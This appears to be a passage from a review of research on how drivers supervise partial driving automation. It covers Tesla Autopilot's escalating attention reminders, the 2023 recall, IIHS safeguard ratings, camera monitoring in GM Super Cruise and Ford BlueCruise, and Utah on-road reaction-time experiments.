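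The study also found no change in the drivers' head movements over those weeks, but this is weak evidence against growing complacency because head movement was a poor measure of attention here. The researchers had hoped to infer from head position whether a driver was looking at the road, but their software classified only 69% of cases correctly, so they tracked only how much drivers' heads turned from side to side. This measure could miss a driver reading a phone held near the top of the wheel, since that takes little head movement.

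Stapel and colleagues found that, on highways, drivers turned their heads less in the manual-only month than they did later when they drove manually by choice. They suggest that drivers may choose manual driving for reasons connected with attention, such as wanting to look around in busy traffic. If so, the manual driving in the Volvo trial was also unrepresentative, and the difference between it and driving with Pilot Assist partly reflects when people chose to use the system. A manual-only month would have given Reagan and colleagues a better baseline.

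Stapel and colleagues also describe a 10-month study of 17 drivers by Morando, Victor and Dozza. With ACC and lane keeping on, the drivers took longer looks at the road but spent a smaller share of time looking at its center. The study lasted long enough for settled habits to form, but it did not have both a manual baseline and observation from the first use. In the NHTSA study, Russell and colleagues found that borrowers responded to requests to hold the wheel about as quickly after four weeks as at the start.

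Drivers who borrow a car for a month know they will soon return it, an artificial situation that longer studies of car owners would avoid. MIT had recorded Tesla owners for years, but Morando and colleagues used those recordings to compare moments within a trip, not to track each driver from month to month. MIT was reportedly following Tesla owners again in 2024. To show how supervision develops, such a study would need to start when owners collect their cars. It would also need to record each software update, because a Tesla's automation can change several times a year.

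## How drivers adapt to attention reminders

The Volvo trial measured how much time drivers spent on other tasks, but not how they responded when the car prompted them to hold the wheel. Mueller and colleagues studied these responses in a separate trial of Tesla's Autopilot, published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Over the month, drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer of them escalate.

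Fourteen people, 12 of them men, each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. They had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The cars ran 12 software versions, from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

### From a gray icon to a lockout

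The study cars monitored attention only through steering torque, the turning force on the wheel. When the system detected none for a while, it showed reminders in up to four stages on the car's only display, a large touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard.

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small gray icon of hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, flashing blue light | None | None |
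| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | As in stage 2, with the light faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon and a notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down; lockout |

After a lockout, the driver cannot switch Autopilot on again until the next trip. Before that point, drivers could end the alert sequence without looking at the road, by turning the wheel slightly, rolling one of the dials on it or pressing a stalk. They nudged the wheel in 66% of alerts and used the dials in 14%. In 3%, the nudge came from a knee or another part of the body.

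In the 72 sequences that escalated, the first stage lasted 13 seconds on average and never much more than 15. Someone reading a phone in their lap could miss the silent icon for that whole time, and a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 440 meters in 15 seconds. The second stage averaged three seconds. The last two stages ran together and lasted about nine seconds in the 16 sequences that got that far. Three sequences jumped from the first stage straight to the fourth, because the timing also depends on the road and on what the driver is doing, under rules that Tesla does not publish.

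### More alerts, fewer escalations

Of the 3,858 reminders, 98% ended in the silent first stage. The rates in the table are estimates from a statistical model with a separate baseline for each driver.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
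| Length of a first-stage alert, in seconds | 3.45 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Number of lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The rate of first-stage alerts was 26% higher in week 4 than in week 1 (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%), while the rate of escalated alerts was 64% lower (23% to 83%). Week 4 was the only week in which the rate of escalated alerts differed significantly from week 1. The share of alerts that escalated fell from 4.6% (38 of 831) in week 1 to 0.8% (9 of 1,113) in week 4.

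Drivers' hand position changed more than the alert rates did. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel when the alert began in 80% of epochs in week 1 and 43% in week 4. If those shares hold for all first-stage alerts, the modest 26% rise in these alerts combines a fall in alerts with a hand on the wheel, from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, and a rise in the more worrying alerts with both hands off, from about 52 to 189.

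Around first-stage alerts, drivers spent 9 percentage points more time on non-driving tasks in week 4 than in week 1, and 9 points more looking off the road, meaning down or over the shoulder. The researchers counted the touchscreen separately because it shows speed and Autopilot's status as well as music and menus. The time drivers spent looking at it fell by 8 points, so the share of time they looked at the road probably changed very little. But looking down instead of at the screen is worse, because drivers are then less likely to see a silent alert or a braking car at the edge of their vision.

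The weekly trends also depend heavily on a few people. Drivers averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381. Because counts can't be negative, a spread that wide means at least one driver had roughly 760 or more alerts, a fifth of the total. The model lets drivers differ in their starting rates but assumes they all follow the same weekly trend. If one heavy user changed habits sharply, the narrow interval around the 26% would overstate the certainty that newcomers in general behave this way.

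### What the drivers learned

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the alert sequence and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. They write in their abstract that drivers learned to respond more quickly to alerts, and IIHS told the public that many drivers had quickly mastered the timing. The evidence for quicker responses is mixed. First-stage alerts became about 0.4 seconds shorter, entirely after week 1. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds) as in week 1 (2.77 seconds).

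Both results can be true because the second measure leaves out drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, which was the case in 52% of first-stage alerts. Those drivers had to learn to turn the wheel, not just hold it. Once they knew this, they could end an alert sooner without moving their hands any faster. This is only a likely explanation, because the preprint does not report alert length separately for the two groups. If it is correct, part of what drivers learned in the first week was how the torque sensor works.

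The fall in escalations is better evidence that drivers learned the timing. To stop a sequence in its first stage, a driver has to notice a silent icon or expect it. Drivers looked at the screen less in week 4 than in week 1, yet they missed fewer silent alerts, which suggests that many had come to expect them. Mueller and colleagues cite Atwood and colleagues (2019), who found that people develop an internal timer for reminders after fairly brief use. However, drivers may also have noticed the flashing blue light in their peripheral vision, so they may not have been relying on timing.

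A direct test of whether drivers learn the timing of reminders would examine steering between alerts. Drivers who knew the interval would nudge the wheel shortly before a reminder was due, preventing the alert. Without an alert there is no epoch, so the study would miss the drivers who had learned the timing best, much as the MIT functional vigilance study missed hazards that never led to a takeover.

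The annotators coded only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side, at most about 25 hours of video out of roughly 200 hours of Autopilot driving, assuming an average speed of 60 miles per hour. The study does not show whether drivers also looked away more the rest of the time. They may have looked away less, if most of their inattention ended in an alert, or more, if they avoided alerts by keeping a knee against the wheel.

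Annotators also could not tell where the driver was looking in 32% of first-stage epochs and 58% of escalated ones, mainly because of darkness or sunglasses. The researchers report that including incomplete epochs did not substantially change the patterns. That is reassuring about the findings on hands and tasks, but the glance data are still missing, and drowsiness is most likely on night drives.

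The trial also did not include manual driving for comparison. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate growing familiarity with Autopilot from growing familiarity with the car. New owners learn both at once, so the result may describe them well even if Autopilot did not cause all of it.

### Twelve lockouts from one driver

The researchers had expected few or no lockouts, but they recorded 16, from four of the 14 drivers. One driver had 12, another had two, and two had one each. Three of the four then tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds, which suggests that they had not seen or not understood the notice.

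Mueller and colleagues interpret the lockouts as the result of prolonged inattention and the decline over the month as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. Neither interpretation is certain. In eight of the nine lockout epochs in which annotators could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was touching the wheel when the first alert began. Annotators could see where the driver was looking in only five of the 16 lockout epochs. Some of these drivers may have been absorbed in a phone with one hand resting on the wheel. Others, especially in the first week, may have thought they were already doing what the screen asked, although a driver who was watching the road would probably have realized the mistake before the continuous tone.

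One driver may account for most of the decline from nine lockouts to one, but the preprint does not give weekly counts by driver. That person may have been deterred, learned the sequence of reminders, or used Autopilot less. To show deterrence, researchers would need to compare each driver's behavior before and after a lockout, for many more than four drivers.

Still, four of the 14 drivers accounted for all twelve lockouts. A lockout doesn't affect most drivers, and it is the only stage that takes the automation away from someone who keeps ignoring the earlier reminders.

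### Shaping behavior or teaching its limits

Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, the study's lead author, said escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but that better safeguards are needed to make that behavior attentive. David Harkey, the IIHS president, put more weight on what the drivers had been taught. In his view, people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

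Mueller interprets the fall in escalations as a real gain, because episodes in which a driver ignored the car for 15 seconds or more became rarer, and long lapses are the most dangerous. Drivers respond to reminders, so carmakers could get better behavior by designing reminders that demand it. She and her coauthors suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster and tightening the timing for drivers who keep triggering them, although they note that nobody has yet tested whether this would help.

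Harkey thinks drivers learned from the alert sequence how long they could be inattentive before anything unpleasant happened, and used that time. The rise in hands-off alerts fits this interpretation. So does the finding that, by week 4, drivers who let go of the wheel after an alert did so about a second sooner than in week 1, treating the reminder as an interruption.

Both readings hold that drivers adapt to whatever the system measures, but they differ on whether the change was good. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure because short lapses may become so frequent that the periods of supervision between them have little value. The number of alerts can't settle this, and researchers would need the length of every glance between reminders at the start and end of the month.

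If drivers adapt to what the system measures, the choice of sensor matters more than the loudness of the alert. Drivers can satisfy a torque sensor by turning the wheel, while a camera requires them to point their face or eyes at the road. This is much closer to supervision, although drivers may find ways around it too.

### Camera monitoring and the 2023 recall

It is unclear when Tesla's cars began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers' attention. Ulitskaya reported that this started in 2021 for the Model 3 and Model Y. The study cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, but Mueller and colleagues state that the camera played no part in Autopilot's monitoring at the time. If the camera did become active in some of the cars, later participants would have received some alerts for looking away, and their results would not reflect a purely torque-based system.

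The larger change came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars after a long NHTSA investigation of Autopilot crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reported that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own monitoring criteria. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining automation that does much of the driving with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. Tesla said in its defect notice that it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

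NHTSA also described how Autopilot's reminders conflicted with its steering. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched its steering off if they turned the wheel too far, whereas the other systems the agency tested paused their steering and then resumed it. Autopilot drivers responding to a reminder therefore had to turn the wheel hard enough for the system to detect but not hard enough to cancel the steering. In 55 crashes, the driver appeared to have cancelled the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA does not say how many of those drivers were responding to a reminder.

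The recall was a software update with five parts, which the agency lists in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Drivers could choose a setting in which one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot and an accidental override switches off both steering and cruise control.
- Attention checks became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
- Monitoring increased in the moments after a driver switches Autopilot on.
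- Repeated forced disengagements brought a one-week suspension, after three or five of them depending on whether the car has a cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the alert text became larger and moved higher on the screen.

Two of these changes address behavior that the field studies recorded. Morando and colleagues found that drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down as soon as they switched Autopilot on, which is when the third change applies. The suspension extends the lockout from one trip to a week, and the driver with twelve lockouts would almost certainly have been suspended. According to NHTSA, frequent warnings can also count toward a suspension even if none escalates. Drivers who stop every alert in its first stage can therefore be suspended, whereas they faced no consequence under the old rules.

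In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars with the update. Without the number of miles those cars drove, the crashes show only that the update did not prevent every crash. In the agency's own test with the cabin camera covered, engineers could not identify any difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began, so a driver could apparently have returned to the old reminders by covering the lens. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the stricter checks after activation, and that drivers could switch off the single-pull setting, even while driving.

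The same letter asked Tesla for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings by month since January 2021 and by week after the recall, along with the miles driven with and without Autopilot. With those figures, researchers could see whether warnings per mile rise or fall after an update across about two million cars, which a study of fourteen drivers cannot show. The figures would not include where drivers were looking, though, and a drop in warnings could mean either that drivers were paying more attention or that they were timing their nudges of the wheel better.

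By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (99%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Therefore, almost no Autopilot drivers still have the reminders that Mueller and colleagues studied.

### What the safeguard ratings ask for

Under the March 2024 IIHS ratings, when a driver's eyes leave the road or their hands are not ready to steer, the car should give two kinds of alert at once, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind or begin slowing down before 20 seconds. By 35 seconds it must be slowing down in any case, and it should then call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

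The 2020 Model 3's first stage was silent and could last 15 seconds, so it would have failed the 10-second requirement. Lexus's Teammate began audible and visual alerts four seconds after a test driver looked away with both hands full, and it started slowing the car after 16 seconds. Seven of the 14 systems gave no two-part alert within the first 15 seconds.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
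|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

The table shows five of the 14 systems. A system's scores for reminders and for monitoring can differ widely, as they do for Super Cruise. Prompt alerts help only when the car detects that the driver has stopped supervising.

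IIHS engineers measure how a car responds when a tester deliberately misuses its automation. They do not measure how owners adapt over a month, so it is reasonable to expect drivers to supervise better in cars that score well, though nobody has checked this against field data. The requirements follow the logic of Mueller and colleagues' results, since earlier alerts leave drivers less time to be inattentive before a reminder.

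The ratings are also old. Harkey said in March 2024 that IIHS would test Tesla's updated software, according to Carrier Management (2024), but the institute's ratings table had not changed by January 2026. IIHS news items from May to late October 2026 include no new safeguard ratings. Carmakers have little to gain from a better score, because safeguards do not count toward the institute's 2026 Top Safety Pick award. That award depends on crash tests, headlights and pedestrian braking, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

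NHTSA has no equivalent program. Its guidance on how driver assistance systems should communicate with drivers dates from 2016. According to Mueller and colleagues, the agency was partway through a multiyear effort in 2024 to collect data on how the safeguards in cars on sale work in everyday driving. Those data could cover reminders from many carmakers and so show whether the pattern in the Tesla trial depends on torque sensing or also appears with cameras.

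### Looser limits in newer software

Tesla can now suspend Full Self-Driving (FSD) for drivers whom the cabin camera catches being inattentive. The threshold is five violations, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). But in December 2025, when an owner asked Elon Musk whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting at the wheel, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states.

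Drivers in the Model 3 trial learned within about a week how long they could be inattentive before the car alerted them. If the software does allow longer phone use in light traffic, drivers would presumably learn the new limits too, although limits that change with traffic may be harder to learn than a fixed interval. Changing limits may also lead drivers to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the road is safe, even when the system has missed a hazard.

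In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer in new cars. Buyers now get only cruise control and have to subscribe to FSD at $99 a month if they want the car to steer (Electrek, 2026). New owners will therefore learn FSD's reminders, while millions of older cars still run Autopilot. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) links the change to a dispute with California's motor vehicle department, which considers the name "Autopilot" misleading.

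In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the cabin camera is obstructed or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to defeat it. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Videos that people happened to post cannot show how common this is or whether it has become more common since the recall, but they do suggest that some drivers can still fall asleep without the car stopping them at once. NHTSA's two open investigations of FSD mainly concern how the software drives, including traffic violations and performance in poor visibility.

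## Hands-free systems that watch the driver's eyes

In the Model 3 trial, drivers could end a reminder by nudging the wheel without looking up. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take both hands off the wheel, but a camera checks that they are facing the road, so a nudge isn't enough. If drivers adapt to whatever a system measures, drivers using these systems should learn to watch the road, or at least to look up often enough to avoid an alert. Most of the published studies cover Super Cruise, largely its first version, in the 2018 and 2019 Cadillac CT6.

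### Maps, cameras and escalating alerts

Super Cruise works only on roads that GM has mapped. The car compares its satellite position with a high-precision map while a camera behind the windshield finds the lane markings. For 2021 and 2022 models, the map covered more than 200,000 miles of divided roads in the US and Canada, according to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*. Ford has mapped over 130,000 miles of North American roads for BlueCruise (Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%*). Because of the maps, drivers don't have to judge whether a type of road suits the automation, as Autopilot drivers had to. They still have to notice hazards the map can't include, such as debris or a stopped car.

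Super Cruise's camera tracks the position of the driver's head, whereas Ford says BlueCruise's checks both head position and gaze, even through sunglasses. Ford also says the car detects a blocked camera, and two Ford systems did so in IIHS's safeguard tests. Head position is the cruder measure because a driver can look down at a phone while still facing forward. Stapel and colleagues had a similar problem inferring gaze from head position.

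When Super Cruise detects that the driver is looking away, the alerts escalate:

1. A light bar on the steering wheel flashes green until the driver looks ahead.
2. If the driver doesn't, the light flashes red, a message tells the driver to take control, and a chime sounds or the seat vibrates. This is a takeover request, and the driver now has to steer.
3. If the driver still doesn't steer, Super Cruise locks itself off until the next time the car starts.
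4. Finally, the car stops in its lane.

Takeover requests for other reasons, such as fading lane lines, don't include the green light. In the 2021 and 2022 models, drivers usually end a request by gripping the wheel in two of its touch-sensitive zones. GM deliberately made Super Cruise harder to override by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, so that hitting a pothole or bumping a pedal doesn't count as the driver taking control. The alert may therefore continue if the driver holds the wheel in the wrong place. Super Cruise stops centering the car while the driver steers, whereas BlueCruise stays on, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

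### How often drivers take over

In 2021, Pnina Gershon of MIT and her colleagues published a study of how drivers moved between manual driving and automation. It covered only Super Cruise, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021), so the car was presumably the CT6 from MIT's loan fleet. Each volunteer drove for a month with cameras running. Drivers moved in and out of automation often during a trip, for example to change lanes, which the car could not do by itself. Gershon had expected them to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway.

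The News Wheel's *Study Shows Drivers Stay Alert When Using Super Cruise* drew a stronger conclusion than these results support. As in Fridman's study, counting takeovers doesn't show where drivers looked between takeovers.

In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues from the University of Michigan and GM analyzed logs that 2,642 customer-owned CT6 sedans sent over the air between February 2020 and April 2021. NHTSA partly funded the study. The logs contain no video. Half of the 304,376 Super Cruise engagements lasted less than 2.6 minutes, and 85% lasted less than 9.4 minutes. When drivers switched the system on again during the same trip, they typically did so within a minute. In 57% of engagements, the driver steered at least once while the system was on.

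Few Super Cruise engagements lasted the 15 to 30 minutes that the vigilance decrement took to appear in the clock tests. Drivers may still have tired over a series of engagements, because the median gap between them was only 49 seconds of manual driving. In the logs, however, drivers responded to takeover requests about 0.2 seconds faster at 56 minutes into a trip than at 15 minutes.

Newer cars give drivers fewer reasons to take over. Since model year 2021, Super Cruise has been able to change lanes itself, and drivers in a follow-up study of 5,829 cars from that year used this feature more often than they overrode the system by steering. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, report 2.8 million miles over about 422,000 engagements, an average of 6.7 miles each, compared with 5.7 miles in the older cars. The difference is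 small and could also come from different car models, roads and traffic, since most of the earlier data date from the pandemic.

MIT researchers have since found that drivers' behavior and the car's motion change measurably several seconds before control passes between car and driver, according to Wu's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026). If that holds across drivers, a car could anticipate some takeovers.

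### When Super Cruise asks the driver to take over

*Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) covers takeovers that Super Cruise initiated, whereas Morando and colleagues studied those that drivers initiated. Fourteen drivers from the Boston area, with an average age of 42, each borrowed a 2018 CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. All had passed driving record checks and received 90 minutes of training.

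Super Cruise issued 265 requests for immediate takeover over 5,514 miles, or about one every 21 miles. The triggers included construction zones, sensor failures and drivers who accelerated too hard. One driver had none and another had 52. Three-quarters of the requests occurred in daylight and 91% on dry roads, so drivers could not have predicted most of them from the weather. The researchers analyzed the 187 requests in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89% of these, the car dropped back to ACC, and in the rest it went straight to manual driving.

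Before the request, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time and both hands on it 3% of the time. The share of hands-free drivers began to fall about 0.6 seconds after the request and settled at a low level after 1.5 seconds. Drivers who started with both hands off took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 17 meters in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver takes over.

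The drivers' eyes took longer to settle than their hands.

| | 10 seconds before the request | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road | 80% | 69% |
| Looking at the instrument cluster | 6% | 24% |
| Looking down or at the center stack | 8% | 3% |
| Length of a long look at the road (85th percentile) | 6.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Shifts of gaze from one area to another | 845 | 1,218 |

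The number of gaze shifts comes from *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, the conference version of the paper, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer. Glances at the road did not begin to recover until 6.1 seconds after the request. Drivers were still looking at the road less than before when the clips ended at ten seconds, so the full recovery time is unknown.

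Gershon and her coauthors think drivers were looking for the reason for the disengagement or checking what state the car was in. The car's design may encourage this, because in the 2021 and 2022 models the driver can press the Super Cruise button within ten seconds of a disengagement to see the reason in the instrument cluster. Looks at the cluster averaged only 0.84 seconds, and drivers almost stopped looking down, which suggests they put other tasks aside. An 11-point drop over ten seconds is only about one second less of watching the road, but it comes as drivers start steering again, often near a feature the automation could not handle.

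The much larger fleet dataset gives similar takeover times. In the CT6 logs, drivers took an average of 2.77 seconds when Super Cruise had reached a limit, 2.72 after a fault and 2.66 after they had ignored an attention reminder. They took about 1.75 seconds when they had already started steering or braking. The cars logged their state only once per second, so LeBlanc and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute values. Inattentive drivers were no slower than those responding to a limit or a fault, but they had already been shown the flashing green light before the takeover request.

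These times measure responses to an alarm. A driver who takes the wheel 2.4 seconds after a red light and a vibrating seat might take far longer to notice a stopped truck that the automation has missed, or might not notice it at all. The study can't show how often that would happen, because it covers only moments when Super Cruise issued a takeover request.

### Whether the camera changes where drivers look

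Drivers mostly did not choose when takeover requests came, so clips of the ten seconds before each request give a fairer sample of ordinary supervision than clips that end in a planned takeover. In these clips, drivers looked down or at the center stack 8% of the time. Morando and colleagues, who used the same categories, found that such glances rose above 18% as soon as Tesla owners switched on Autopilot.

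The comparison favors the camera, but many other things differed. The Tesla drivers owned their cars, while the Cadillac drivers were screened volunteers in a university's car, and Tesla puts more functions on its center screen. Some Cadillac drivers may also have seen a construction zone coming and looked up before the request. The published Super Cruise results don't include the share of glances over two seconds, so nobody can compare the long glances.

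The logs provide indirect evidence on the longest looks, because these trigger reminders.

| | 2018–2019 CT6 | 2021 models |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,642 | 5,829 |
| Months of data | 14 | 10 |
| Miles on Super Cruise | 1.7 million | 2.8 million |
| Engagements with at least one attention reminder | 47% | 49% |
| Reminders resolved before a takeover request | 91% | 90% |
| Times a car stopped in its lane | 6 | 19 |

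The abstract of the CT6 paper gives 57% instead of 47%. That appears to be a mistake, because 57% is also the share of engagements in which the driver steered, and the later study found 49%.

By a rough estimate, CT6 drivers got an attention reminder every five miles, compared with every three miles in the Model 3 trial. About 33,000 of the takeover requests that the CT6 team could classify followed a reminder. If these were the 9% of reminders that drivers failed to resolve, there were about 367,000 reminders in 1.7 million miles. Some of the CT6 reminders were probably false, because the light can also flash when the camera loses track of the driver's face.

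Drivers still regularly looked away long enough to trigger reminders, and they usually looked back when the light flashed. We would expect this if the camera cuts the longest glances short but doesn't prevent them. The logs don't include shorter glances, which trigger no reminder. Every car had the camera, so we also can't tell from the logs how the same drivers would have behaved without it.

Over 14 months, 32% of the CT6s that used Super Cruise had at least one lockout. In the 2021 models, 2.1% of 248,883 takeover requests ended in a lockout, or about one every 540 miles. Drivers in the Model 3 trial had one every 760 miles, though most came from a single person. Not every lockout indicates inattention, because Super Cruise locks drivers out after any unanswered takeover request, including one that a driver tried to answer by holding the wheel outside the sensing zones.

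Gershon expects drivers to adapt to cameras much as they adapted to torque sensors. In an April 2026 statement after federal investigators examined two fatal BlueCruise crashes, she described "check behaviors", brief glances that satisfy the monitoring system without fully restoring attention. A driver can look up just long enough to avoid the alert, then return to the phone (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026)). She gives no figures for how common this is. Such a glance should still be safer than nudging the wheel without looking up, because the driver briefly sees the road.

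Researchers could measure check behaviors by timing drivers' looks at the road between long glances away. If drivers often look ahead for only half a second before looking down again, the camera is counting them as attentive when they are barely paying attention. An even better study would lend people the same car with the gaze alerts on for some and off for others, though a carmaker might reasonably refuse to let researchers turn the alerts off.

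### No long record of the same drivers

No published study appears to have tracked the gaze of drivers in hands-free cars for longer than a month. Gershon and colleagues combined each driver's data for the month, so their results don't show whether the fourth week differed from the first. The IIHS and MIT trials that compared weeks used Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, and GM Authority's *Motorists Multitasking While Using Partial AV Systems, IIHS Study Shows* (2024) notes that they did not include Super Cruise. Drivers in two of the three Volvo groups did more secondary tasks over time, but this increase may or may not occur when a camera is watching the driver.

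The study that comes closest to testing change over time lasted ten days. For *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) lent Super Cruise cars to 12 people around Washington, DC, and recorded 698 lane changes that the system attempted, 510 of which it initiated itself. Drivers checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulder for nearly all completed lane changes, whether they or the car did the steering, and they kept doing so as they gained experience. The researchers, one of whom works for GM, call for longer studies to confirm this.

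A lane change prompts the driver to look, so the result provides little evidence about drivers' attention on uneventful miles in one lane. Drivers in the 2021 fleet also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often per mile with Super Cruise on, so they may check their mirrors much less often overall, even if they check them at every lane change.

The public numbers on BlueCruise cover use, not attention. *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (Mixon, 2026) reports that Ford had put 1.22 million cars with the system on the road by January 2026, more than half a million of them in 2025. Total hands-free miles rose 88% in 2025, but the number of cars grew by about 70%, so most of the increase probably reflects new buyers rather than drivers who rely on the system more each month.

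Field data on Teslas with camera monitoring are just as scarce. Interviews in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* include drivers whose car switched the automation off because they weren't paying attention, but the examples mostly involve steering-wheel torque. One driver forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call, and another found it hard to show the car that a hand was on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot. Nobody appears to have repeated the Model 3 trial in a car whose camera checks the driver's eyes.

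GM's logs could fill part of the gap without any new cameras. They cover individual cars for up to 14 months, long enough to compare each owner's rate of reminders in the first month with the rate a year later, but LeBlanc and colleagues published only totals for the whole period. The team plans a third study, of 10,000 cars from model year 2025, in which Super Cruise also works on undivided roads and changes lanes automatically. A rising rate of reminders per mile in those cars would be the first direct sign of complacency among drivers monitored by a camera. A falling rate would be harder to interpret, because drivers could be supervising better or just looking at the road often enough to avoid reminders.

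## Controlled drives on real roads before and after practice

In the field studies, drivers chose when to switch the automation on, so automated and manual driving happened on different stretches of road and in different traffic. Researchers can remove most of that difference by fixing the route and telling each driver which mode to use. Psychologists at the University of Utah ran two such experiments on interstates near Salt Lake City. In the second, they lent drivers the car for six to eight weeks and then repeated the test.

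### First drives by 71 newcomers

McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot*, recorded drivers' brain activity with scalp electrodes. Theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen with mental effort, while alpha waves further back tend to weaken as a person takes in more visual information. Neither differed between manual driving and partial automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025) summarize the study in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* and report that the 71 drivers were 21 to 64 years old and spent about 80 minutes on the road.

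Lohani and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, tested what appear to be the same people in the same four cars. They found no difference in heart rate, heart rate variability or reaction time, and their Bayesian analysis strongly favored no difference. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence about people on their first day with the technology. The Utah team suspected that novelty had kept these drivers alert.

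### The same test after six to eight weeks

McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, therefore tested 30 other newcomers twice. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) give the full account in the team's report for the AAA Foundation, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. Fourteen volunteers drove Teslas, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6, all from model years 2017 to 2019. They trained for 90 minutes before the first test and commuted in the car between the tests.

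One route was a straight, busy stretch of I-15 with five lanes each way and a 75 mph limit. The other was a winding mountain stretch of I-80 with two or three lanes and a 60 mph limit. On each route, drivers went out in one mode and came back in the other, with a researcher in the car. The order of the modes varied between drivers.

A device taped to the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver then pressed a button worn on one finger against the steering wheel. People respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. Average reaction time was 354 milliseconds in the parked car and 450 milliseconds on the road.

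| Reaction time in milliseconds | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| I-15, manual | 431 | 419 |
| I-15, automation | 476 | 439 |
| I-15, difference | 45 | 20 |
| I-80, manual | 435 | 434 |
| I-80, automation | 483 | 479 |
| I-80, difference | 48 | 45 |

Drivers responded more slowly with automation from the first day, which conflicts with the earlier finding of no difference. Manual driving added about 75 milliseconds to the response time measured while parked, and automation added about 40 more. After practice, the extra delay from automation fell by more than half on the easy interstate but barely changed on the mountain road.

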